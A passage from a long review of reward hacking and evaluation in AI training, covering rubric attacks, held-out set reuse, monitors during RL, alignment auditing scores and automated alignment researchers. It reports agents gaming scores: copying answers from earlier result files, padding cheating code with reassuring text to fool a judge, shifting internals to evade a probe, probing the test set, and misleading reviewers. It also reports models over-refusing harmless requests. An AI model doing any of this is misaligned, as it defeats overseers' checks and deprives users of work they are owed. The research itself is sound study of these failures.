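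Rubrics often state the same requirement more than once, which weakens the method. If two criteria reward a numbered list and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, both are hidden only 25% of the time. *Block dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and hides them together, so the reward for the list disappears half the time. It improved quality by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in the reported comparisons. The 2.8-point gain came from the medical model that the researchers ran twice, and in the other pair of runs block dropout did about one point worse.

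Dropout also can't make up for a criterion missing from the rubric. If the retailer's rubric doesn't penalise false promises, hiding some of its other criteria gives the assistant no reason to avoid making them.

### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, RubricArmor, that looks for missing criteria before training begins. A language model first writes a rubric from the prompt alone. Another copy of the model, the attacker, then tries to write an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task. In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

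A judge first confirms that the answer passes the rubric. A separate quality judge, which never sees the criteria, decides whether the answer's alleged fault is real and serious. If it is, a repair model rewrites the rubric. The system accepts the new version only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer agrees that the valid criteria were kept. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted change.

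Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Rubrics written directly from the prompt gave the better answer the higher score 70.1% of the time on average across nine sets of pairs, counting ties as half. RubricArmor's repairs raised this to 77.1%, removing a little under a quarter of the errors. The best rival method reached 74.0%.

Accuracy was higher when the attacker wrote answers with deliberate faults. It was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible faults without writing an answer, and 72.8% when it wrote answers that met the rubric but had no deliberate fault. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals. On one benchmark, the average rose from 4.4 criteria to 4.7, so most of the improvement came from sharper criteria.

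Yang and colleagues then trained three small models on rubrics from each method. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. AlpacaEval 2.0 is a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. Before this training, the smallest model's win rate on it, corrected for answer length, was 15.6%. The rate rose to 18.2% with the direct rubrics, 22.8% with those from the best rival method and 24.3% with RubricArmor's.

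These results show that better rubrics can produce better models, but they are weaker evidence about reward hacking. Yang and colleagues did not track the rubric score and true quality during training, so nobody can tell whether quality would have fallen later or how much of the gap the repairs closed. As indirect evidence, they point out that the gains remained after correcting for length and style, which are common targets of reward hacking.

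The attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer also all run on the same model. If that model wrongly treats a policy as allowing refunds after 60 days, the attacker is unlikely to propose promising such a refund as a fault, and the quality judge may dismiss the fault if it is proposed. As in Christiano's exchange with Wentworth, a failed search for flaws doesn't prove that none remain. Training may also find exploits that a few prompted attacks miss.

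RubricArmor and dropout address different faults, and the retailer could use both. It could first attack and repair the rubric, then hide some of the criteria during training while always keeping a few, such as the ban on false promises. No experiment has yet measured the combined effect.

### Gaps and the generator's ability

These studies give little evidence that the gap grows with the generator's ability if the task and evaluator stay the same. In the dropout experiments, larger models had fewer over-credited criteria, with or without dropout. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their weak-judge medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. At the original size and both larger ones, the share of new credits that the panel rejected began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The panel rated the larger models' replies higher, but those models exploited the judge at about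 the same rate.

Developers give more capable agents longer work, so the task rarely stays the same when the model improves. In SpecBench, a stronger model tends to have a smaller gap on a given task, but the gap tends to grow as the task gets longer. A team that moved from building a parser to building a kernel when it upgraded its model could therefore end up with a larger gap than before.

The rubric experiments also used fairly small generators, and much stronger models checked the results. A company training its most capable model has no stronger model to check it. Researchers could study that situation by training increasingly capable generators against one fixed judge, until the generators were clearly better at the task than the judge. The researchers would need experts with enough time to find faults in the replies that the judge had missed.

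## Can independent checks catch the gap during optimisation?

A team can keep some evidence, such as unused test cases or a second judge, separate from the score it is optimising. The team needs this separate evidence even if its evaluator is perfect, because picking the best of many candidates inflates the winner's score.

Suppose the retailer writes 100 versions of its assistant's prompt, each of which would pass 80% of customer questions in the long run, and tests each version on 200 cases. The standard error of each pass rate is √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 2.8 percentage points, and the highest of 100 independent results is typically about 2.5 standard errors above the average. The top-scoring version therefore appears to pass about 87%, although it would pass about 80% of fresh cases. This gap is *selection error*. It is smaller if the team tests every version on the same 200 cases, because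 the versions' sampling errors are then correlated.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper on machine-learning competitions, uses a standard limit on such errors. If a team chooses *k* candidates before seeing any results and tests them on *n* cases, the chance that any measured pass rate is more than *ε* from the truth is at most 2*k* × exp(−2*ε*²*n*). With 100 candidates and 200 cases, the team can be 95% sure only that every measured rate is within about 14 points of the truth. Getting within three points takes about 4,600 cases, and testing 1,000 candidates instead of 100 raises that only to about 5,900.

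### How a held-out set wears out

That limit no longer applies once results on the held-out cases influence which candidates the team tries next. Blum and Hardt demonstrate this with an attack on a contest leaderboard. Suppose a contest has 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers, and a contestant submits 400 lists of random guesses. About half the lists score slightly above 50% by luck. The contestant keeps those lists and takes a majority vote among them on every question. The combined list would score about 57%, while the best original list would score only about 52%. On any other questions, the combined list would still be right half the time, because the gain comes only from what the contestant learned about the hidden answers from the scores.

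A developer can accidentally do much the same by keeping each prompt edit that raises the held-out score and then combining the edits. The error of an ordinary leaderboard grows at least as fast as √(*k*/*n*) under the attack, but only as √(log *k*/*n*) when the candidates are fixed in advance.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reveals less. It keeps a record of the best score so far. If a new entry beats that score by more than a set margin *η*, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of *η*. Otherwise it repeats the old one. Scores run from 0 to 1, so the published score can change only about 1/*η* times, however many entries people submit. With a suitable margin, the error in the best score is at most of the order of

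(log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3),

and no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log *k*/*n*).

On 1,785 real entries from a contest on the competition website Kaggle, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. That contest had little overfitting to prevent, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm. The guarantee is also weak for small test sets. For 100 versions and 200 cases, the expression above is about 0.37, or 37 percentage points, before multiplying by an unknown constant. Sharing information between accounts weakens the guarantee further. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that if one contestant holds *M* accounts, keeping the error within *ε* takes about *M*/*ε*³ cases, ignoring logarithmic factors. Teams in one company that share results from the same held-out set may have a similar problem.

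*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a reusable held-out set that can answer questions about more than the best score. Its algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a result on the development cases with the same result on the held-out cases. If the two are close, it reports only that they are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out result with random noise added, which limits how much the answer reveals about any single case. With *n* held-out cases, the number of questions *k* can grow exponentially with *n*, as long as the number that expose overfitting grows no faster than *n*². However, Thresholdout does not report differences below the threshold, and in a later error bound from *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019), the possible error rises with the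 threshold.

The retailer probably has too few cases for either guarantee to help much, but it can still limit what staff learn from them. Staff could find out only whether a new version clearly beats the old one, and save a separate set of cases for a single final test. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) describes a final test of this kind. After an automated process had revised prompts for extracting facts from hospital discharge summaries, the researchers locked the prompts and ran them once on the held-out records.

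### New cases and new evaluators

Fresh test cases show whether a system has been fitted too closely to the old ones. If the retailer's assistant passes 95% of its development cases but only 84% of fresh ones under the same judge, the team has probably tuned it to details of the development cases. SpecBench's hidden tests exposed a related fault, programs that worked only for the features the visible tests checked.

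Now suppose the assistant passes 95% of both sets under the judge, but staff approve only 82% of the same replies. The assistant has probably learned to satisfy the judge, and testing it on more cases with the same judge would not reveal this. A new evaluator can reveal it if it does not reward the same faults. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o was not independent in this way, because the test and the training both used thumbs-up ratings.

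*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) is the original account of the production case in which an edited prompt raised a judge's pass rate without improving the work. The system reviewed contract clauses for breaches of policy. Human reviewers had recorded whether each clause broke the rules, which words were at fault and why. A model judge then compared the system's explanations with the reviewers'. An automated optimiser edited the system's prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed preamble full of terms the judge favoured. That preamble alone raised the pass rate to 80.0%.

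The same judge would probably have passed explanations of new clauses just as readily. The system's unchanged precision at finding defects exposed the trick, because the wording of an explanation doesn't affect whether the system has found a real defect.

Teams that tune a judge need held-out cases for the judge as well. Wahi adjusted the prompt of a code-quality judge until its scores exactly matched the reference scores for 80% of 15 code directories. Across all 54 directories, the scores matched for 51.9%. A model had supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54, so the second figure only partly measures agreement with people. *AutoRefine* (2026) uses a safer procedure that revises a code judge's prompt on one set of labelled code changes and chooses the final version on another.

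Tuning may also fail to give a judge an ability it lacks. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested judges that checked clinical notes for omissions. Optimising their prompts changed how readily they flagged omissions, but did not make them better at telling complete notes from incomplete ones.

### Frozen partitions and impossible test cases

Wahi's later system divides its test cases into training and held-out groups at the start and never changes the split. The models that diagnose failures and draft prompt edits see only the training cases. The component that runs the tests reports only the overall pass rate for the held-out cases.

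In the largest set, optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. Wahi thinks such similar gains are unlikely to be coincidence. But the held-out gain amounts to only two cases, and rerunning an unchanged system could move its result by one, so the evidence that the improvement carried over is modest. Most of the other held-out groups had four to eight cases.

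The system also applies fixed rules that can reject an edit even if a judge model approves it. An early prototype showed the need for them when an optimiser meant to improve a judge's prompt replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained any scores, so the scoring code filled in 3 out of 5 for everything. These default scores happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ones, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The prototype treated the ruined prompt as an improvement until a person noticed. A simple check that replies still contained scores would have rejected the edit.

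An edit can satisfy the rules and still not work, so the system also retests after each change. Over about fifty rounds, Wahi logged 13 rejections and reversals. In six of them, a judge model had approved an edit that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

One of the most useful checks was an error in an answer key. In a set of 47 contract cases, one key required the system to flag a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal breach of policy. No honest review would do that, yet some runs scored 47 out of 47. The agents had found files of earlier results in their workspace and copied the expected answers. Without file access, the same system scored 68.1%.

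Wahi now plants impossible cases deliberately, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. In the later framework paper, Wahi warns that passing such a case does not prove cheating, since a badly written case or a bug could also produce a pass. An agent that copies only some answers might avoid detection. The team should leave these cases out of the pass rate, because a good system ought to fail them. Impossible cases also detect only some kinds of reward hacking. They would probably have missed the preamble that swayed the explanation judge, because it did not depend on seeing the answers.

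### Discarding models or training on the test

A team with a good independent test can either use it to discard bad models or add it to the training reward. Alignment researchers have debated this choice for tests of whether a model has aims its developers did not intend, but the same arithmetic applies to the retailer.

Suppose 10% of the retailer's training ideas produce an assistant that is honest about refunds, and an honesty test passes 90% of honest assistants and 10% of dishonest ones. If the team trains 1,000 assistants without using the test and then tests them all, 90 of the 100 honest assistants pass, as do 90 of the 900 dishonest ones. An assistant that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being honest.

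Now suppose the team rewards assistants for passing the test, and a dishonest assistant can pass with a small change in behaviour. Nearly all the assistants then pass, but still only 10% are honest, so passing is no longer useful evidence of honesty.

Bayes' rule gives the general relationship:

odds of honesty after a pass = odds before the test × P(pass | honest)/P(pass | dishonest).

When the team uses the test only to discard assistants, this is 1/9 × 9 = 1, or even odds. Training on the test pushes the last ratio towards 1, which is the argument for keeping the test separate from training.

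But training on the test may also make more of the assistants honest in the first place. If training made 60% of them honest, the team would do better than by discarding, even if the test became worthless. If it made 30% honest and reduced the ratio from 9 to 3, the odds of honesty would be 3/7 × 3, or a 56% chance. Such gains are more plausible early in training, when becoming honest may be easier for a model than faking honesty.

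Discarding is also expensive. Only 18% of the assistants in the example pass, so the team would have to train between five and six on average to get one that does. A company that can afford only two training runs has more reason to improve the first one's chances. The calculation also assumes that the ideas succeed or fail independently, but if the first eight fail, they may share a fault that the ninth has too. And if the team uses each failure to design the next attempt, the test becomes less reliable, as a held-out set does with repeated use, though probably more slowly than if training optimised against it directly.

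### Monitors in the training reward

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested what happens when a monitor's verdict affects training. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, in three settings where it learned to exploit the reward without being prompted to. They ran every experiment ten times, always with a KL penalty.

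In the main setting, the model solved programming problems and could cheat by overwriting the function that ran the tests. In the second, it answered medical questions and earned partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In the third, it wrote biographies and could raise its score by inventing facts.

Two kinds of monitor checked the model's programming answers during training. One was a much larger model, Qwen3 235B, which judged the output. The other was a *probe*, a small classifier that checked the numbers the model computes internally for signs of reward hacking. When either monitor flagged an answer, the model lost reward. In most runs, the model still learned to cheat. The final model trained with the judge solved only slightly more problems honestly than before training, and the one trained with the probe solved slightly fewer.

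The model had learned to evade both monitors. Under the judge, it surrounded its cheating with reassuring text, and 29% of its cheating answers included an explanation after the code, compared with 5% in unmonitored runs. With the probe, it first found kinds of cheating that the probe already missed. Later its internal activity also changed, so the probe rated the same text as less suspicious than it would have in the original model. Training against a monitor can therefore make the monitor less informative.

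Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that made mistakes at random, to separate accuracy from resistance to evasion. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. Random mistakes, like noise in a score, gave the model no pattern to exploit.

The rewards help explain the result for the 90% monitor. A successful cheat earned 3.5 points and a flag subtracted 3, so cheating earned 3.5 − 0.9 × 3, or 0.8 points on average. An honest attempt earned 0.5 points for code that ran and another 3 if it solved the problem, which happened about 35% of the time. After subtracting the penalties for false alarms, honest attempts averaged about 1.25 points. By the same calculation, a monitor with random errors has to be right about 83% of the time before honest attempts earn more than cheating.

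Wong and colleagues then compared three ways of using a monitor: subtracting a penalty proportional to its suspicion score, subtracting a fixed penalty when the score passed a threshold, and *screening*, which means dropping flagged outputs from training. They also varied the size of the penalty and how readily the monitor flagged outputs.

Small or rare penalties failed because the model could incur them and still cheat. Larger and more frequent penalties reduced cheating but gave the monitor more weight in the objective the model was optimising. With the probe, the model's internal activity also changed more. When the penalty was proportional to the suspicion score and had double weight, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only incorrect answers. Screening prevented the internal changes under the probe, but the model still found cheats that the probe missed. Screening brought no benefit with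 the judge.

Adding easier programming problems, which gave the model more chances to earn reward honestly, also cut the share of unmonitored runs that learned to cheat from 100% to 60%. A stronger judge, GLM 5.1, did no better than Qwen3 235B on a fixed test before training, but models trained under GLM 5.1 ended up solving 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% under Qwen3 235B.

The researchers applied these lessons to the other two settings, using more sensitive monitors, easier problems, a stronger judge and screening for the probe. Compared with training without a monitor, the improved judge cut reward hacking by 23.2 percentage points in medical chat and 86.2 points in the biographies. The improved probe cut it by 22.4 points in medical chat and about 9 points in the biographies. The experiments used one small model and loopholes the researchers already knew. A company that did not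 know what its model was exploiting would find it much harder to set a monitor's threshold or tell whether a penalty had worked.

### Panels with shared biases

Using several judges can make evasion harder, but less so if they make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three judges wrongly passes 10% of bad replies, and the retailer accepts a reply only if all three pass it. If their errors were independent, just 0.1% of bad replies would get through. But if 2% of bad replies have a confident tone that fools all three, and the judges' other errors are independent, the panel passes about 2% of bad replies, nearly all of them confident ones. That is a fifth of a single judge's error rate, but an optimiser can make those confident replies much more common.

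Wong and colleagues found evidence that judges share weaknesses. In three runs where the model trained against Qwen3 235B, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. Three other judges, which were not used in the training, were between 30% and 34% less accurate on the same runs. Adding them to a panel would have given less protection than one might expect from judges built by different developers. The researchers caution that stronger judges or better prompts might have reduced the effect.

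An *ensemble* of reward models works on the same principle. A team trains several models and lowers an output's score when they disagree, so that one model's extreme error has less effect. Wahi cites a 2024 study by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title says that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". A team choosing judges for a panel should therefore check whether the judges overrate the same outputs. Agreement among them is weak evidence of quality if they all give higher scores for the same vocabulary.

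### Private benchmarks

Public benchmarks can become less informative across a whole industry. Even if nobody sees the questions in advance, a company that knows which tasks a benchmark covers has a reason to train for those and neglect the rest. Truong, Wang and colleagues use game theory in *Strategic Evaluation* to argue that a benchmark with a fixed, published list of tasks cannot reliably prevent this if the list omits anything important.

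They propose choosing the tasks at random from a private collection. In the simplest version, the evaluator draws a single task after the developer has finished its model. The developer's best strategy is to do well on every task it thinks might come up, in proportion to how likely it considers each one. This may include tasks the evaluator has never thought of, because the developer doesn't know what the collection contains. The loss to society is at most

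4*B* × TV(*μ*, *π*).

Here *B* is the largest difference any two models can have on one task, *μ* is how much each task matters in real use, and *π* is how likely the developer thinks each task is to appear. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between the shares that *μ* and *π* give to any group of tasks. A developer whose expectations are badly wrong could still neglect important tasks.

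A score from one task is very noisy, so an evaluator would normally use more than one. But developers also learn something about the collection from each round. If there are *N* relevant tasks and the evaluator reveals *k* of them in each of *t* rounds, the limit on the loss grows as *kt*/(*kt* + *N*), assuming the developer's expectations were right at the start. With 400 relevant tasks, the limit reaches 20% of its maximum after 25 rounds if the evaluator reveals four tasks per round, and 67% if the evaluator reveals 32.

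Truong and colleagues show that an evaluator can counteract the leak by continually adding kinds of task it had neglected, for example after users report failures. Adding new questions of the same kinds would not be enough, because developers would still learn what to specialise in. In a simulation based on 48 AI systems' results on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge benchmark, the loss kept growing when the mix of tasks stayed the same, but rose and then fell when the evaluator corrected the mix.

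The simulation assumes that developers respond rationally to the benchmark and that evaluators can identify what they have missed. Secrecy also makes a benchmark's mistakes harder to find, because outsiders could not check a private collection for tests that reject correct work, which OpenAI was able to do with SWE-bench Verified.

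## Does raising a fixed number advance alignment research?

Researchers, like companies, can specialise in a benchmark. *Alignment research*, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, has few agreed benchmarks, and researchers disagree about whether more would help. The question became practical in 2026, when AI agents in two Anthropic studies worked for days at a time to raise alignment scores.

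### A score for auditing methods

*Alignment auditing* means investigating a model for hidden goals or unwanted behaviour. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) proposes a way to score auditing methods. One team trains a test model with a known flaw. An *auditing agent*, an AI system that investigates on its own, then tries to find the flaw without being told what it is. Researchers repeat the audit many times with different tools and judge each tool by how much it raises the agent's success rate.

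Suppose a team secretly trains a copy of the retailer's assistant to steer customers towards one courier. If the agent discovers this in 20 of 100 audits only by talking to the assistant, and in 45 of 100 when it can also search the training data, the search tool has raised its success rate by 25 percentage points. In Anthropic's first tests of this kind, the most useful tools were training data search and tools for interpreting the model's internal computations.

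Marks argues that without a fixed number to raise, alignment researchers can't tell which lines of work are succeeding, so they rely on the opinions of a few senior people, and newcomers don't know what to work on. By contrast, researchers who design model architectures agree that a better design is one that predicts text more accurately with the same amount of computation. This measure is imperfect too, but Marks says researchers rarely exploit its faults.

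Marks claims only that the auditing score is the right kind of measure of progress. When he wrote, Anthropic had just one high-quality test model for open-ended audits, and had to both tune and test the agent on it. Tuning can also give the answer away, because most of the work in an audit is thinking of what to suspect, and a prompt that hints at the flaw makes the rest easy. Marks also wants test models whose flaws arose by accident, such as the sycophantic version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew.

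### Ngo's objection and Marks's reply

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that "numbers-go-up science" is a contradiction in terms. He thinks a bad metric is worse than none because it draws people towards the wrong work. He also argues that the most important advances change which problems matter, so nobody can list beforehand what they will solve. Predicting what Darwin's theory or special relativity would explain was about as hard as inventing it, and physicists who had fixed their targets after Galileo would have missed most of what followed. Because the field is confusing, Ngo would rather have junior researchers unsure what to work on than confidently optimising a proxy someone else designed. His argument applies criteria drift to a whole field, whose members learn what to measure as their understanding changes.

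Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none and said he had never recommended metrics in general. He thinks solving a problem nobody else can solve is good evidence of insight, as the first atomic bombs were for nuclear physics. In his view, Ngo's argument would count against setting any concrete problem in advance, even one without a metric. He asked for specific reasons to think the auditing score was a bad target.

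Ngo gave none, so his objection does little to weaken the case for the auditing score. It is a better argument against making every alignment researcher pursue one score. Some researchers can compare auditing tools by success rate while others remain free to ask whether the audits look for the right things.

### Test models and the real problem

Two other commenters on Marks's post raised more specific doubts. Fabien Roger thinks most of the difficulty and value lie in building good test models. He expects an auditing method to succeed almost always or almost never on a given model, so he learns little from an average that rises from 50% to 60%. Across ten test models, that rise could mean that a tool made one hopeless case easy or helped slightly with all ten. Researchers should therefore report the success rate for each test model as well as the average. Marks agreed about the test models,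 but pointed out that a human auditor who has learned the answer can't repeat the audit, while an agent can start afresh each time.

Ryan Greenblatt's main worry is that the test models will differ too much from the AI systems that would be most dangerous. Current models are bad at concealing secret aims, so simply probing their behaviour works well, but he doesn't expect that to work on the most dangerous systems. Good test models also take a long time to build. Marks estimates that the first one took 8 to 12 months of full-time work, though he thought he could build another of similar quality in 1.5 to 3 months.

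*AuditBench* (2026) supplies many more. Its 56 models combine 14 planted behaviours, including sycophancy and secret political loyalties, with two ways of planting them and two levels of training to resist discovery. Its experiments also revealed a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool suggests accurate explanations but the agent fails to use them well. A low score may therefore reflect a weakness in the agent rather than in the tool. Because the researchers planted every flaw, the benchmark makes audits easier to compare but doesn't settle Greenblatt's doubt.

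### Performance gap recovered

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had given agents an alignment score to raise directly. The research problem was how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The weaker model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The score is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

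PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best achievable accuracy − teacher's accuracy).

The best achievable accuracy is what the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the weak teacher picks the better of two chat replies 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels. If the strong model reaches 70% after learning from the teacher, it has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5. If it did worse than the teacher, its PGR would be negative. With a gap of 20 points, each point of error in the strong model's measured accuracy shifts the PGR by 0.05.

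The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23, equivalent to 64.6% accuracy in the example. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, proposing methods, running experiments and sharing their findings in a forum. Their best method reached 0.97, equivalent to 79.4%. The agents' work cost about $18,000 in model use and computing.

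In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), each agent began with a different, deliberately vague research direction. When agents started without these directions, they soon settled on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human score.

### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to score well without learning anything about weak supervision. In the maths task, which asks whether a given answer is correct, they noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right. In the programming task, they worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models were usually correct. They also wrote tests and ran the code. This is a sensible way to check a program, but it bypasses the weak teacher, and the study was about learning from that teacher.

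Other exploits used the scoring system itself. Agents trained many versions that differed only in their random starting numbers, kept the luckiest, and used it to train the next generation. They also extracted correct answers from the test set by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score went up. They did this for the five answers they were least sure of.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, such as ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the score, but neither Anthropic nor Wen and colleagues explain how, so readers can't judge how many exploits the team might have missed.

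The headline result of 0.97 came from the chat task, which the researchers chose because it was harder to game. But unlimited scoring let the agents optimise against the task's test set, so the result probably includes some selection error. Results on the other two tasks are better evidence, because the agents had not developed their methods on those tasks. The best method reached 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on programming. The second method the researchers transferred reached 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on programming.

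The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The result improved by 0.5 points, which could have been chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. The method estimates when the teacher's labels are likely to be wrong and corrects them using the strong model's own preferences. Those preferences were too weak on the production data, perhaps because the researchers only asked the model to choose between A and B. The trial shows that a high PGR on small models need not carry over to production, but nobody reported trying the 0.97 method there.

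### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, extended the approach to ten faults, including deception, sycophancy, privacy violations and obeying malicious instructions hidden in data (*prompt injection*). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to retrain a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor, and the search lasted up to 48 hours.

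The agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated what share of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the agent's method closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies *k* numbers and takes the *k*th root. A method that closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks scores about 43%. One that closes 90%, 90% and 0% scores zero, so an agent can't make up for ignoring one benchmark by excelling on the others.

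The researchers also guarded against the earlier exploits. Agents never saw the test questions, and a monitor read their code before allowing a training run. Each agent had to write up its method before seeing the result, much as a medical researcher registers an outcome in advance.

The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for exploiting rewards) of the distance. They closed 82% for deception, and Anthropic's announcement also gives an average of 85% over several runs.

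The announcement states that the fixes did not degrade capabilities, which is a stronger claim than the paper's evidence supports. A method failed the capability check only if its 95% confidence range on a test of knowledge, arithmetic or instruction-following lay entirely below the original model's, so the check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods scored lower on instruction-following, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, and one method lost 10 points in arithmetic. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged.

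### Tests outside the score

For each fault, the researchers kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The highest-scoring method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. They then used the hidden benchmarks to choose among the leading methods and applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, where the gains persisted.

The researchers also tested these methods with Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents a scenario, talks to the model under test for one, three or five turns, and tries to provoke the fault. A model judge then rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The retrained models scored better than the originals for almost every fault and conversation length. Petri is a useful separate check because the researchers had not used it to select these methods. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and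 the judge, so the audit may miss faults that this model overlooks.

For two faults, the researchers audited methods from different places on the leaderboard, using three-turn conversations:

| Model or method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

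Moving from the bottom of the leaderboard to the middle produced nearly all the improvement, and moving from the middle to the top added little or nothing. For deception, the difference between the middle and winning methods is within the margin of error, so this is not clear evidence of overoptimisation. It does suggest that moving from the middle to the top may have had little practical value. Chen and colleagues caution that four methods for each of two faults are too few to distinguish a true plateau from slow improvement, and the small models may have had little room to get safer.

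Using several benchmarks mattered a great deal. When agents optimised only one prompt-injection benchmark, their winning method closed 70.9% of the distance on it and 69.4% on the benchmark that the researchers normally kept hidden. On two other benchmarks from the usual set, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, the latter being worse than no training. A team that relied on the hidden benchmark alone would have thought the method worked generally.

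### Comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each published on at least one of the faults. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the participants had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

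The comparison favoured the agents because the people could not test or revise their ideas. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per fault, used the results of each to plan the next, and reported the best score, which luck tends to inflate. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, but a single round of feedback might have changed that. The paper acknowledges that the participants may not represent the strongest alignment researchers.

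Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results either. They did about equally well in 30 runs with such an idea and 30 without. All of them had read the same survey of earlier human research, so the result suggests that one more idea adds little when agents can search a well-studied problem cheaply, not that human ideas are useless. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

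A monitor checked the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the suspicious ones in full and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by luck. In ten, it had imitated a benchmark's format in the training data, and in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer. Some attempts fell into more than one group. None of the 39 became a winning method. The monitor was helped by agents that wrote down what they were doing, including one that described resubmission as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". An agent that hid its intentions would be harder to catch.

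### Evaluation as the bottleneck

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Anthropic says more cautiously that it "could" move that way. The August study supports Wen and colleagues' conclusion for problems that already have a reasonable metric. Agents produced methods quickly and cheaply, but whether those methods worked elsewhere depended on the choice of benchmarks.

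In a further experiment by Chen and colleagues, twelve agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of harmful behaviour in a 32-billion-parameter model, this time with Petri as the score. The top submission scored 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because it refused harmless requests more often than the original model. The best submission they accepted scored 21.6 and only just passed the refusal check. Excessive refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections. Without the refusal check, the best score would have been more than twice as high, but the model would have been less useful.

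In another run, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, on about 2,400 examples. The retrained model closed 65% of the distance to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic describes this as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. However, the agent had an advantage in this comparison because it was optimising the audit used to measure its success. A model could match the released version on these ten faults and still be worse on others.

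The claim about the bottleneck is much weaker for problems without a score. Both studies began with tasks that the researchers could already measure, so neither can show that ideas are plentiful elsewhere. If a fault is too new or rare to have a benchmark, the agents have nothing to optimise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that researchers study proxies because alignment can't be measured directly, and that misjudging what a result implies can lead to systematic errors that nobody detects.

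Chen and colleagues think their task avoids much of this danger because an objective benchmark measures whether a fix works. But people chose what each benchmark measured. To choose the hidden test for deception, for example, they had to decide that lying under pressure and lying on instruction were separate problems. Designing an evaluation therefore requires some of the understanding that Ngo wants researchers to pursue, and a mistake in the design affects every method the agents try.

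### Evidence that would favour Marks or Ngo

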